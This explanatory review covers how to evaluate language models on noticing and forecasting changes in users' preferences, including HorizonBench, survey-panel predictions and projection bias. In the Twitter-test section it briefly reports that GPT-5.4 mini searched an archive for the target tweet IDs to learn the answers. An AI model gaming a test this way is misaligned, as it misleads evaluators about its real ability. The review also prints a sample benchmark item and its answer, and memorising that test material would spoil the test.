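Suppose a test covers 200 wishes, of which 40 change. The no-change baseline is right about the 160 that stay the same, so it scores 80%. A model predicts that 50 wishes will change. In 20 of these cases it is right about both the change and the new wish, and the other 30 are false alarms. It misses the remaining 20 changes.

| | No-change baseline | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Changed wishes predicted correctly | 0 of 40 (0%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
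| Unchanged wishes predicted correctly | 160 of 160 (100%) | 130 of 160 (81%) |
| All wishes predicted correctly | 160 of 200 (80%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

The model has lower overall accuracy than a baseline that assumes nobody ever changes, but it found half of the changes, and the baseline cannot find any. The ranking also depends on how many changes the tester included. If the model's success rates on changed and unchanged wishes each stayed the same, it would overtake the baseline once more than 27% of wishes changed. If 80 of the 200 wishes had changed, the model would have scored 69% and the baseline 60%.

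Results for changed and unchanged wishes should therefore be reported side by side, because a model could score perfectly on changed wishes alone by predicting change every time. It also helps to report that only 20 of the 50 predicted changes (40%) were real. Whether finding 20 changes is worth 30 false alarms depends on what the assistant does with the forecasts.

The model could have scored better by giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. Scored only on whether each wish changes, its predictions contain 50 errors in 200, for a Brier score of 0.25. The no-change baseline scores 0.20, so the model's skill is −0.25. Suppose the model had instead given a 40% chance of change to the 50 wishes it flagged and 13.3% to the other 150, matching how often each group changed. Its Brier score would be 0.147, for a skill of 0.27 against no change. Against a forecaster who gives every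 wish a 20% chance of changing (Brier score 0.16), its skill would be 0.08. The model would have to learn those percentages from earlier users, because the test's results aren't available when it makes its forecasts.

The 50% is also imprecise because it is based on only 40 changes. If the wishes were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 35% to 65%. It would probably be wider if the 200 wishes came from 20 people, because one person's wishes tend to change together. A tester can allow for this by resampling people rather than individual wishes when estimating the uncertainty.

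### Looking further ahead

Accuracy normally falls as the forecast horizon lengthens, but the no-change baseline usually gets worse too. If a model's accuracy drops from 75% at three months to 65% at a year while the baseline drops from 80% to 55%, the model has become more useful because it now beats the baseline. Each horizon needs its own baseline and separate results for changed and unchanged wishes.

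Lin and colleagues' simulation shows the same pattern, although for a national index, not one person's wishes. Its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 3.69 points for monthly estimates, 5.66 at three months and 6.78 at six. Copying the last known value gave errors of 4.20, 7.15 and 8.45, so the simulation's error was 12% lower for monthly estimates, 21% lower at three months and 20% lower at six.

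When data is split at a single date, forecast horizons can still vary widely. *SplitLight* applied a common rule to a well-known collection of film ratings, putting the latest tenth of all actions in the test set, and the test period lasted more than two years. An average score over that period mixes forecasts for next week with forecasts for the year after next.

The same people and the same wishes should appear at every horizon, or a drop in accuracy may only reflect who stayed in the study. Li and colleagues' dataset helps here because every participant completed every survey. But it allows six comparisons between surveys two weeks apart and only one between surveys twelve weeks apart, so every twelve-week outcome comes from the final survey. An unusual event in that fortnight, such as a public holiday, could look like an effect of the longer horizon.

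## Testing whether a model notices that a wish has changed

Even the no-change baseline depends on knowing what the user wants now. A tester with survey data can look this up, but an assistant usually has to work it out from conversations. Suppose Ruth's assistant forecasts in May what she will want in July. If it missed the late shifts she mentioned in April, it will assume she still wants the 6 a.m. class. It may then estimate how fast people tire of early classes, although she has already stopped wanting them.

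It therefore makes sense to test updating before forecasting. Otherwise, a wrong forecast for July could mean that the model can't predict change, or only that it started from an outdated preference. A tester can tell which by asking the model in May both what Ruth wants now and what she will want in July.

### How HorizonBench builds a question

HorizonBench is the most detailed test of updating so far. Li and colleagues start with a simulated user and use a program to store the user's preferences as a network. Each preference has a definite value, such as "storytelling" for how the user likes emotional support structured. Links join preferences that tend to change together, so a change of diet can affect which restaurants the user likes and then what they plan with friends.

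To change some of these preferences, the program selects a linked group of them. A language model then writes a life event that could plausibly alter the whole group, along with the new preferences. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without saying what they now prefer. Later conversations follow the new preferences and may reveal them indirectly, but in many histories the event is the only clue.

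A finished history averages 163,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about as much as a 400-page book. The user then asks for help with something the preference affects, normally at least 30 days after they last expressed it. The model sees five possible replies and must pick the one that best suits the user now. The replies are meant to differ only in which preference they serve. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies serves the old one, and a model that picks it has probably remembered the old preference but failed to update.

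The options in a multiple-choice question can give the answer away. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Natural Personalization* that models scored well above chance when choosing among four replies to a user, but closer to chance when judging whether a single reply was suitable. They suspect that models pick the odd one out. To prevent this, Li and colleagues showed each candidate question to five models without the full history, and kept it only if all five got it wrong. They kept 4,245 of 45,006 candidates, and about 59% of those kept concern a preference that has changed.

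### The restaurant owner's debate

One of the simulated users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a traditional Asian restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she wants someone to listen and not lecture. She likes its image about calligraphy and asks for more stories like that, so the program records storytelling as her preference. Over the next two months, her life events include a restaurant fire, a community rebuild and a national heritage award. In November, the program changes her recorded preference from storytelling to a step-by-step action plan.

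On 4 December she is preparing for a live radio debate the next day about rezoning her block, which developers have called "blighted". After some practice she says she is still shaky and asks for "a confidence jolt". The five replies are:

- a story in which she walks to City Hall at dawn
- three steps, with lines to write on a card and rehearse
- a series of reflective questions
- a list of quick tips
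- gentle reassurance

The correct answer is the three steps, and the story serves her old preference.

A careful human reader could easily get this wrong. Someone who asks for a confidence jolt might want quick tips, and it isn't obvious why a fire or an award would make a person prefer steps to stories. Mei Ling might also like stories after a breakup and steps before a debate, in which case her preferences haven't changed. But the debate alone doesn't reveal the answer, because the question passed the filter, which means none of the five filtering models chose the three steps.

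### What the models scored

The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average (95% interval 1.1 to 4.2). When they got a changed preference wrong, they chose the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

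The filter explains how a model can do worse than guessing. Suppose a model learns nothing from the history and picks whichever reply seems most natural. The filtering models probably did much the same, and the filter kept only questions they all got wrong, so this model will usually be wrong too. Average accuracy was 11.9 points higher with a looser filter that required only three of the five to fail. The 52.8% therefore does not estimate how often an assistant would serve a real user correctly. It is more useful for comparing models, although four of the filtering models were also among the 25 tested, which put them at a disadvantage.

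Both average effects are small. The models got about 75 of every 100 questions about changed preferences wrong, and the excess of old-preference choices accounts for 4.2% of those errors, or about three answers. On average, the models also answered only 27.9% of questions correctly when the preference had never changed, so most of their errors must have some other cause, such as failing to find the preference or to apply it.

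The excess also comes mainly from one of the three models that generated the users and questions:

| Model that generated the questions | Questions | Extra difficulty of changed preferences | Errors that chose the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 2.9 points | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 2.8 points | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 2.5 points | 24.6% |

The last two average 25.0% when weighted by number of questions, which is no excess. But the extra difficulty of changed preferences is about the same for all three generators.

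Even 25% may be the wrong comparison, because the wrong replies may not be equally plausible. A language model proposed the other wrong values to contrast as strongly as possible, whereas the old value came from the user's own history. A better comparison would be how often models choose the old-preference reply when they see no history.

More evidence of the new preference did not reliably improve accuracy either. On o3's questions, the models averaged 20.8% when the history expressed the new preference more often than the old one, and 34.4% when it expressed the old one more often. On Gemini 3 Flash's questions, they did slightly better when the new preference was more frequent, at 25.5% compared with 22.3%. If the models had been tracking what users revealed, their accuracy should have risen as users expressed the new preference more often.

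### What happens when the user states the change

The 200-question experiment on two newer models is better evidence of a failure to update. All of its questions concern changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra answered 28.5% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. In 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53% of Gemini 4 Argon's, the model chose the old preference, far more often than if its errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

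When a sentence stating the change was added to the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra gained 22 points (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and Gemini 4 Argon gained 11 (3 to 19). On the questions from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-6 Astra gained 24 points and Gemini 4 Argon gained 16, so the gains were not confined to o3's questions.

An extra sentence might help only because it draws attention to the life event. To check this, Li and colleagues tried two other sentences on 195 of the questions. One conveyed the new preference without naming it. The other mentioned the event and then said that the user had finally cleared out their email inbox.

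| Sentence added to the relevant conversations | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 57.9% |
| States the new preference | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Conveys it without naming it | 44.6% | 64.6% |
| Mentions the event and an email inbox | 27.2% | 62.6% |

The irrelevant sentence made no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score and the paraphrase raised it a great deal, so the model had been missing the new preference. Gemini 4 Argon's result is less clear. It scored only two points higher with the paraphrase than with the irrelevant sentence, so a reminder of the event, or chance, may explain part of its gain.

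The models also found it harder to infer a new preference from a life event alone, such as a promotion or an illness, than to notice it in the user's later behaviour. Given the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 51.4% on the 109 questions where the life event was the only evidence. On the 91 questions where the user had also expressed the new preference later, they scored 35.2% and 65.9%.

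GPT-6 Astra got about half the questions wrong even when the user stated the change, so updating cannot be its only problem. It may also be poor at judging which reply fits a preference it has been told about. It identified the intended preference 82% of the time when it read each reply separately, but that is a different task from choosing among five replies mid-conversation.

### Whether the recorded answers are right

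A model can also lose marks because the recorded answer is debatable. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues gave three people the user's old preference and what the user said about the life event, and asked which of five values described the user afterwards. A majority chose the recorded answer for 86.7% of the questions, including 70% where all three did. For the other eight questions, at most one person chose it.

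The filter probably increases the share of questions whose recorded answer is wrong, because the five filtering models are unlikely to give that answer. If 1% of the 45,006 candidates had wrong recorded answers and half of those passed the filter, about 225 would remain, making up 5% of the final benchmark.

On the 42 questions where all three people agreed with the recorded answer, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3%. When the user stated the change, Gemini 4 Argon scored 83.3% and GPT-6 Astra 57.1%. Gemini 4 Argon therefore noticed most of the changes that people agreed on and gained little from being told about them. GPT-6 Astra still missed most of these changes when the user didn't state them.

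The 25 other models averaged 29.9% on these 42 questions, slightly above their 27.9% on unchanged preferences. Debatable answers could therefore explain the whole 2.7-point difference between changed and unchanged preferences. But 42 questions are too few to settle this, and nobody selected the unchanged questions for agreement in the same way. Anyone building a similar benchmark should have people check every answer against the short evidence and report results separately for the questions they agree on.

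### Searching the record and keeping notes

Assistants with months of records usually search them or keep notes, because reading everything each time is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues replaced the full history with the ten turns that a keyword search ranked highest. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. Results were about as bad with two methods that search by meaning, and with the ten latest turns.

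The keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. This makes sense, because a request for confidence before a debate shares few words with a conversation about a heritage award. Outdated information, however, can be easy for a search to find. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a memory system for assistants, points out that an old memory can remain highly relevant to a request after it has stopped being true.

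Taking notes did not help either. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each read the relevant conversations and wrote up to 400 words of notes about the user, having been told to record any changed preference and the reason for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 21.5% when it answered from its notes and 27.0% when it read the conversations. Gemini 4 Argon scored 42.0% from its notes and 58.0% from the conversations. A model can only write down a change it has noticed, and short notes may leave out details that would have helped it notice the change when answering.

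Notes may work better if the system checks its old ones whenever it learns something new. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that does this and marks outdated entries so that the assistant won't rely on them. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0% on a test the same team designed, so other tests are needed to show how well the method works elsewhere.

### What the other tests add

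In Chao and colleagues' test, the wording of a request strongly affected whether a model noticed a change. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The test then asks directly whether the user still cycles to work, makes a request that assumes they do, or asks for a commuting plan without mentioning either fact. When the old and new information concerned the same fact about the user, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the change 92% of the time when asked directly, but got only 30% right when the request assumed the old information still held. Testing only with direct questions will therefore overestimate how well an assistant handles requests that users make out of habit, based on outdated information.

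Many of these scenarios concern what users can do rather than what they want. Someone with a broken leg can't cycle this month but may miss it badly. If the assistant deletes cycling from her profile, it will start from the wrong information when it forecasts what she'll want in the summer.

In an earlier benchmark, PersonaMem, users mostly state their changes. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models of the time scored 60–70% on recalling facts and tracking changes, but 30–50% on using the user's latest situation in a reply. Those models are now old, but GPT-6 Astra's errors after a stated change suggest that the difficulty remains. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) made the task harder by having users reveal their preferences indirectly.

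Multiple-choice tests can't show whether an assistant mixes old and new preferences in the same answer. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, score free-form answers with

score = *P* − λ(1 − *F*), with a minimum of 0,

where *P* is the share of required current details that the answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated details that it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated details divided by the total number of details checked. Suppose a question has four current details and two outdated ones. An answer with three of the current details and one of the outdated ones scores 0.75 − (2/6 × 0.5) = 0.58. Without the penalty it would score 0.75. When Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong recommendations from the best memory system, they traced 16 to outdated preferences. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels, and the system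 recommended a historical biography.

Users can also add new preferences while keeping their old ones. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' *PERMA* (2026), simulated users reveal new preferences or add detail to old ones while getting help with ordinary tasks. Memory systems that linked related conversations did better than a search of the raw dialogue, but still had trouble keeping a consistent picture of the user over time and across topics. For example, a user who says they like Italian food and later asks for somewhere quiet has added a condition, and an assistant that treats this as a change of taste will lose the preference for Italian food.

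### Seeing changes that are not there

Results for unchanged preferences help identify a model that assumes every life event changes every preference. A more precise test would use events that did not change a preference and include a reply that wrongly assumes they did.

In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) tried to measure both kinds of error using 2,400 written or simulated histories in which users' opinions sometimes change in response to evidence. Models with access to earlier sessions received one score for tracking these changes and another for holding steady in sessions without new evidence. GPT-4o scored 0.83 for tracking and 0.61 for steadiness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between tracking and steadiness.

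The evidence for a trade-off is weak. Across all seven models, the two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5, and GPT-4o is the main exception. The steadiness score is also flawed. It is one minus the cosine similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change that human annotators recorded. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two changes point in the same direction. If the annotators recorded no change, the formula gives a perfect score of 1 however much the model's estimate moved. If they recorded a small change, a model that followed it gets a lower score. A better score would be the average distance the model's estimate moves in sessions where the user's opinion stayed the same.

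Passing moods are another source of false changes. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, describe language models as "state-blind", meaning their replies hardly depend on the user's current state of mind. They gave three models 127 questions, each accompanied by one of six descriptions of the user, such as distressed and seeking reassurance, or driven and keen to act. Adding any description changed the replies, but the choice of description made little difference.

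The experiment is only loosely related to updating. The models (GPT-4o and two smaller ones) are old, and they read a description of the user's mood instead of having to notice it in conversation. Many of the questions came from public opinion surveys, where a good answer may not depend on the user's mood. Harry and colleagues also compared replies by overall similarity of meaning, which could miss a kinder opening sentence.

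The same study estimated how much people vary from one situation to another. A language model rated three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users on 26 psychological scales, and about 74% of the variation was between posts by the same person. If people vary that much, an assistant should hesitate before treating one unusual message as a sign of lasting change. But *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that this share includes measurement noise.

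Most of the 74% within-person variation could be noise. If the ratings were pure noise with a variance of 1, the average of three ratings would still vary between users, with a variance of 1/3. Without a correction for this, the between-person share would be (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 25%, leaving 75% within people. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their between-person figure contains this sampling error, and their 74% is almost exactly the 75% that pure noise would produce. Their two methods of rating the same scale also had an average correlation of only 0.06. The ratings contain some information, since posts in a forum about depression scored higher on neuroticism, but the 74% is not a usable estimate of how much people's states vary.

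## Testing whether a model predicts wishes before they are expressed

HorizonBench, from Li and colleagues, tests updating, but several other studies test forecasting, and models have had some success at it. However, a model can do well on most of these tests by knowing what a person is like, and people who never change are the easiest to predict. There is much less evidence that models can predict a change in what someone wants.

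### Predicting next month's recommendations

Alexandre's Twitter test resembles the work of an assistant that looks for things its user might like. For each of five prolific users, an AI agent could search the user's tweets up to June 2024 but had no web access. It then received a list of books, films, organisations and other things that people had tweeted about in July. For each item, it gave the probabilities that the user had endorsed it, spoken against it, or done neither. About a fifth of the 980 items came from the user's own July tweets. The rest came from the ten accounts the user replied to most, and counted as neutral.

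Answering "neutral" every time would be right for 80% of the targets. With the first prompt, every model was right less often than that, and every model had a worse Brier score than a forecast that gave all targets the same probabilities. Alexandre tried the task by hand, after an hour of reading per user, and didn't do well either.

A coding agent then read the logs and found that the models gave high probabilities on weak evidence. It rewrote the prompt to explain what probability to give for each strength of evidence. After a second rewrite, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 85% accuracy, an AUC of 0.84 and a skill score of 0.25 against constant probabilities. It got about 49 more of the 980 targets right than always predicting "neutral" would. The ranking is more useful than this gain suggests, because the user endorsed about 70% of the targets the model picked out, compared with 20% of the full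 list.

These scores probably overstate how well the method would work for a new user. The coding agent revised the prompt using logs from the same task, so the new wording may suit these five people in particular. The agents also checked their predictions against the expected mix of labels, which an assistant wouldn't know in ordinary use. A fairer test would include many more than five users, with the prompt revised on some and scored on others.

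The labels are a bigger problem. If a friend of Ruth's praised an album in July and Ruth didn't mention it, the album counts as neutral for her even if she loves it. The second rewrite made this explicit by telling the agents to multiply the probability that the user wrote the tweet by the probability that the user was being positive if they did write it. A model can estimate the first probability partly by noticing that an obscure subject sounds more like one of the friends. Alexandre defends the measure by arguing that a public recommendation means more than a click because it puts the user's reputation at stake. That seems right, but it only makes the positive labels trustworthy. Asking the five users to rate some of their friends' targets would show how many of the neutral labels are wrong.

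The outcomes also date from before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen some of the tweets. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini searched the archive for the ID numbers of the target tweets, which would have revealed who wrote them. It found nothing because the archive stopped in June.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can predict changes in taste, because someone who has recommended science fiction for ten years will probably recommend more of it in July. Alexandre suggests using the same June archive to predict endorsements in August 2024 or July 2025, and measuring how fast the scores fall. This would be an easy way to estimate how quickly tastes change, although scores could also fall because new books and films came out that nobody had discussed by June.

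### How much the person's own history adds

A model can predict someone's behaviour fairly well from what people in general would do, as the digital twin studies found. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this general knowledge from knowledge of the individual. They gave models the past writing of 500 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and asked which position each user would take in a new discussion. Discussions had about six possible positions on average, so a random guess would be right 17% to 20% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 27.5% of the time, the small open model Qwen3-8B 26.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.5%.

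Models were much better at listing what a user might say than at choosing the right answer from the list. When Gemini 3.7 Flash had to propose four answers, the user's real position was among them 73% of the time. In those cases, the model picked the right one only 35% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

Zhao and colleagues' own method scored each position twice, first directly and then by checking it against the user's past comments. It was right 28.0% of the time. When they replaced the comments in the second step with another user's, accuracy fell to 25.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first step still used the right person's history, so the swap doesn't measure everything the history contributed. It is still a useful control, and swapping the history in both steps would strengthen it.

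A person's history is also a poor guide if the person isn't consistent. In *DRACULA* (2026), people chose which actions a research assistant should take when preparing a report, and later chose again. GPT-5, given a user's history, predicted the first choices about as well as the user's own second choices did (F1 scores of 0.664 and 0.672, where 1 is perfect). Despite the similar scores, GPT-5 had room to improve, because it did better than the inconsistent users and worse than the consistent ones. One user first asked for a report on fall detection to begin with definitions for its audience, but later dropped the request because they already knew what a fall was. The user had first meant to share the report and later meant to read it themselves. Their taste may not have changed, and a model would have needed to know who the report was for to predict the second choice.

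### Predicting what people watch and buy

Behaviour logs provide many more outcomes than tweets do. *PET* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 8 billion parameters to predict what share of a user's future activity would fall into each category, such as 40% drama and 25% comedy. The correct answer is the actual share of the user's later actions in each category. The study scored the predictions as rankings, using a measure called NDCG that equals 1 when the user's most frequent categories come first in the right order. On film ratings in 19 genres, PET scored 0.863. This was 55% higher than the same model's score when it wrote out a ranked list, and 20% higher than the score of a ready-made ranking model.

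Neither comparison is a no-change baseline, which would copy each user's earlier genre shares. Such a baseline might also score highly, because PET estimated that users' interest in drama, comedy and action was fairly stable over time. Without it, the score of 0.863 could mean that the model predicts how tastes develop, or only that it can identify the genres a person already likes. Zhang and colleagues also trained on the first 80% of each user's sessions instead of splitting everyone's data at one calendar date. This can leak later information into training, because one user's training sessions may come after another user's test sessions.

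On a short-video platform, Zhang and colleagues used 30 days of history to predict the next 14 days across 78 categories. For highly active users' less popular interests, PET scored 0.197 and the platform's own ranking model scored 0.024. The platform's model was a weak baseline here because, by their description, it is heavily optimised for popular videos. PET scored slightly higher, 0.208, with only 14 days of history. More history didn't help in *APeB* (2026) either, where models predicting choices from shopping and media records were no more accurate with 240 records than with 60.

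*Vela* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes a newer test and a method for training models on records of users' activity on a social media platform. The test hides roughly the last third of a segment of each user's activity. Scores on its 982 tasks ranged from 51.5 to 64.0 out of 100, but the tasks mix predictions with requests to summarise a user or explain something the user did. In a separate test that is closer to pure forecasting, models ranked a set of products and were scored on the share of the user's actual purchases that appeared in the top 20. Models with 31 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters all scored between 41.7% and 45.5%. Training a 35-billion-parameter model on about 75,000 tasks raised its score on the main test by 11.5 points and its score on purchases by 0.2 points.

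### Predicting survey answers years later

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used the Dutch LISS panel to predict 500 people's answers to its regular questions in 2023. GPT-5.4 received different amounts of information about each person, all from before 2023:

| Information about the person | Answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|
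| None | 47.8% |
| 34 background facts, such as age and income | 50.7% |
| Background facts and a written profile based on earlier answers | 52.1% |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to the question | 53.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best result of the three models in the study, at 53.6%. Adding earlier answers to the background facts improved GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 2.4 points.

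The earlier answers came only from one-off surveys and didn't include the person's last answer to the regular question the model was predicting. The study therefore can't show whether the model would beat the no-change baseline, but a tester could easily add this comparison because the panel repeats its regular questions. The spread of the personas' answers was closest to real people's on family, politics and religion, and furthest on personality, leisure and social life, where an assistant would need the personas most.

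Ziems and colleagues included people's previous answers. They used the Americans' Changing Lives panel, which surveyed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The last survey before 2019 was in 2011, so the models had to forecast eight years ahead. The best model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time, which is hard to judge without a no-change baseline.

Ziems and colleagues also estimated how much larger models would help. They measured how error on this task fell with more training compute across 85 small models, and how error related to accuracy in 35 larger ones. If these trends continue, raising accuracy from 65% to 70% would take over 1,000 times as much compute, and accuracy would never exceed about 77%. Using the same method, they estimated that raising accuracy from 72% to 90% on one psychology experiment would take only about 40 times as much.

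The projections extend far beyond the models they are based on, none of which had more than 70 billion parameters or any training after pretraining. They are weak evidence about current models, which get much of their reasoning ability from later training. Newer tests give mixed results on whether size helps. Larger models gave better-calibrated predictions in the Twitter test, but size made little difference to predicting purchases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on Hacker News than a model with 8 billion parameters. These results don't show that size is irrelevant, but larger models can't recover information that a person's history doesn't contain.

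Other kinds of model have the same difficulty. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) used years of detailed data about individuals, but its machine learning procedure predicted outcomes little better than a simple one. Some of what happens to people may just be hard to predict from surveys.

### Predicting who will change

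Lin and colleagues ran the most informative test of whether a model can predict individual change. They asked 1,999 American adults five questions about their finances and the economy on 25 September 2026, and repeated the questions in October and November. Of these, 1,034 answered all five questions every time. For each of them, a language model played a respondent with the same September answers, demographic details and financial circumstances. It compared economic figures and headlines from different dates and judged whether things looked better or worse for someone in that position. A fixed rule then turned these judgements into predicted changes in the person's answers.

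Contrary to what Lin and colleagues say, the predictions use more than information from the first survey. The personal information all comes from that survey, but the simulated respondents also received economic statistics and headlines from the *Guardian* up to the start of each later survey. By 20 November, this period included the midterm elections and a fall in share prices, which nobody could have read about in September. The study therefore tests whether a model can work out how a person will react to events it has been told about, whereas a true forecast would also have to predict the events.

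The simulation predicted well how gaps in sentiment between groups would change. Lin and colleagues compared 14 pairs of groups, such as people with and without shares, over the eight weeks. The predicted and actual changes in the gaps had a correlation of 0.93, or 0.77 without the comparisons between political parties. The size of a predicted change could still be far off. Democrats' sentiment rose by 11.2 points relative to Republicans', but the simulation predicted a rise of 18.3.

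The model did much worse at predicting which individuals would change. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.30, but most of this came from people who started unusually high or low and moved back towards the average. Among people with the same starting sentiment, the correlation was 0.089, so the predictions explained less than 1% of the remaining variation. This correlation is probably not due to chance, since it was higher than in 999 of 1,000 trials that shuffled the predictions among people with similar starting points. It was 0.005 over the quiet first four weeks and 0.059 over the next four, when the news was more dramatic.

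Simple methods also had smaller errors than the simulation:

| Method of predicting the eight-week change | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| No change | 29.10 |
| Simulated respondents | 27.72 |
| Simulated respondents, with psychological traits added | 28.14 |
| Movement towards the average | 25.14 |
| Regression on demographic and financial details | 25.43 |
| The same regression, with psychological traits added | 24.93 |

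Measured by squared error, the simulation's skill score was 0.09 against the no-change baseline and −0.22 against movement towards the average. The last three methods had an unfair advantage because they learned from other participants' November answers. A forecaster in September would have had to use an earlier panel, and might have missed the overall drift in sentiment that autumn. Even so, the no-change baseline is easy to beat when so much of the change is people returning to their usual level.

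The psychological traits, which included optimism and how secure people felt about their income, contained predictive information that the language model didn't use well. Among people with the same starting sentiment, adding the traits to the regression raised the correlation between its predictions and actual change from 0.034 to 0.168. Adding them to the simulated respondents lowered the corresponding correlation from 0.089 to 0.040.

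Sentiment about the economy is also more a belief than a wish. The survey came closer to measuring wishes when it asked how likely people were to buy a vehicle in the next three months and how much they had spent on durable goods, but predicted changes in sentiment did not significantly predict either answer. These results are consistent with the simulation's success on national indices, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average over many households.

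*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) tested more directly whether models can predict a change of mind. On a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and award a badge to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers cut discussions off partway through and asked two Llama 3.1 models how likely the original poster was to award a badge. Both models did worse than a baseline that gave every discussion the same probability, with skill scores of −0.22 for the smaller model and −0.35 for the larger one. Rescaling the probabilities raised the scores only to −0.02 and −0.03. The result shows that reading part of a discussion doesn't guarantee a better forecast than knowing how often people change their minds, though these are old models, and changing one's mind in an argument is different from losing interest in a gym.

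### When to follow a trend

Suppose Ruth has rated the 6 a.m. class ten times, and the ratings seem to be falling. A forecaster could predict that her next rating will match her average or her latest rating, or could continue the decline. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LATTE*, a method for predicting how a user will write their next review, work out when each approach is best. If her true rating moves by *g* points between surveys and each answer has random noise with variance σ², the expected squared errors after *n* ratings are

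average of all ratings: ((*n* + 1)*g* ÷ 2)² + σ² ÷ *n*

latest rating: *g*² + σ².

The average is out of date but smooths out noise, while the latest rating is current but noisy. A straight line fitted to all the ratings has no systematic error if the drift is steady, but is more sensitive to noise than the average. With ten ratings and noise of about one point (σ² = 1), the errors in predicting Ruth's next true rating are:

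| Drift per survey | Average | Latest rating | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 points | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 points | 2.82 | 1.09 | 0.47 |

The line predicts better than the average only when the drift exceeds about 0.11 points per survey, or roughly one point over the ten surveys. If Ruth's ratings fell because of a new job, the drift wouldn't be steady and the line could be badly wrong. A model can beat a person's latest answer just by smoothing out noise, so a tester should also include the person's average as a baseline.

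LATTE gives only indirect evidence that following a trend helps. On Amazon reviews, its text overlapped slightly more with what users actually wrote (0.259 on a scale from 0 to 1) than text based on a fixed profile did (0.219). But a generated review can share more words with the real one even if the model did not predict a change of taste.

Two simulations of the same person can also differ by chance, which a tester could mistake for a predicted change. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared pairs of answers from the same simulated respondent with those of real people surveyed ten days apart. The real people switched sides on a question 8.1% of the time. With one language model, existing simulation methods switched sides 14.9% to 18.1% of the time, although nothing about the simulated people had changed. With another model, most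 methods switched less often than the real people did. A tester should run each simulation several times with the same date to measure this variation, then subtract it before counting predicted changes.

Models can also predict the direction of a change but not its size. When *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested six models on how cultural attitudes had shifted between two periods, the models followed the direction of larger shifts but underestimated their size. These shifts had already happened and were in whole populations, so forecasting how one person's wishes will change should be harder.

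### Later answers and changed answers

Language models can predict a person's later answers and choices better than chance, and information about the person usually improves the predictions a little. Much of this accuracy comes from knowing how people in general behave and which of a person's tastes are stable. That can be enough for an assistant to recommend a film next month, but not to predict whether a user will still want early classes in the spring.

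The best evidence on predicting change is Lin and colleagues' correlation of 0.089, but it concerns beliefs about the economy, and the predictions relied on news from after the first survey. None of these tests shows that a model can forecast changes in an individual's wishes more accurately than simple baselines when it uses only what was known at the time. Most of the tests didn't measure this, so they don't show that it is impossible either.

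The 13-week dataset from Li and colleagues would allow a better test. A model could forecast a participant's ratings in the last survey from their first ratings and planned events. The tester could then compare the model's errors with those from predicting no change, predicting movement towards the average, and using the participant's own forecasts. The data are already public, so the tester would have to use a model trained before the data were released or repeat the surveys with new people.

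## Testing for projection bias

A model's forecasting errors can be random or systematic. If Ruth says in January that she loves the 6 a.m. class, a model may wrongly predict that she will be almost as keen in April, and make the same mistake about every other user who is keen today. People make this mistake about themselves, and economists call it projection bias. Language models may have learned it from text in which people describe their plans. It is worth testing for because testers can correct an error once they know its direction and size.

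### The formula

The standard model comes from Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. Utility here means how much a person gets out of something, and it depends on the person's state, such as how hungry or tired they are. The model is

predicted utility = (1 − α) × true utility in the later state + α × utility in the present state,

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the person predicts their later tastes correctly. If α is 1, they expect to want exactly what they want now, which is the no-change baseline.

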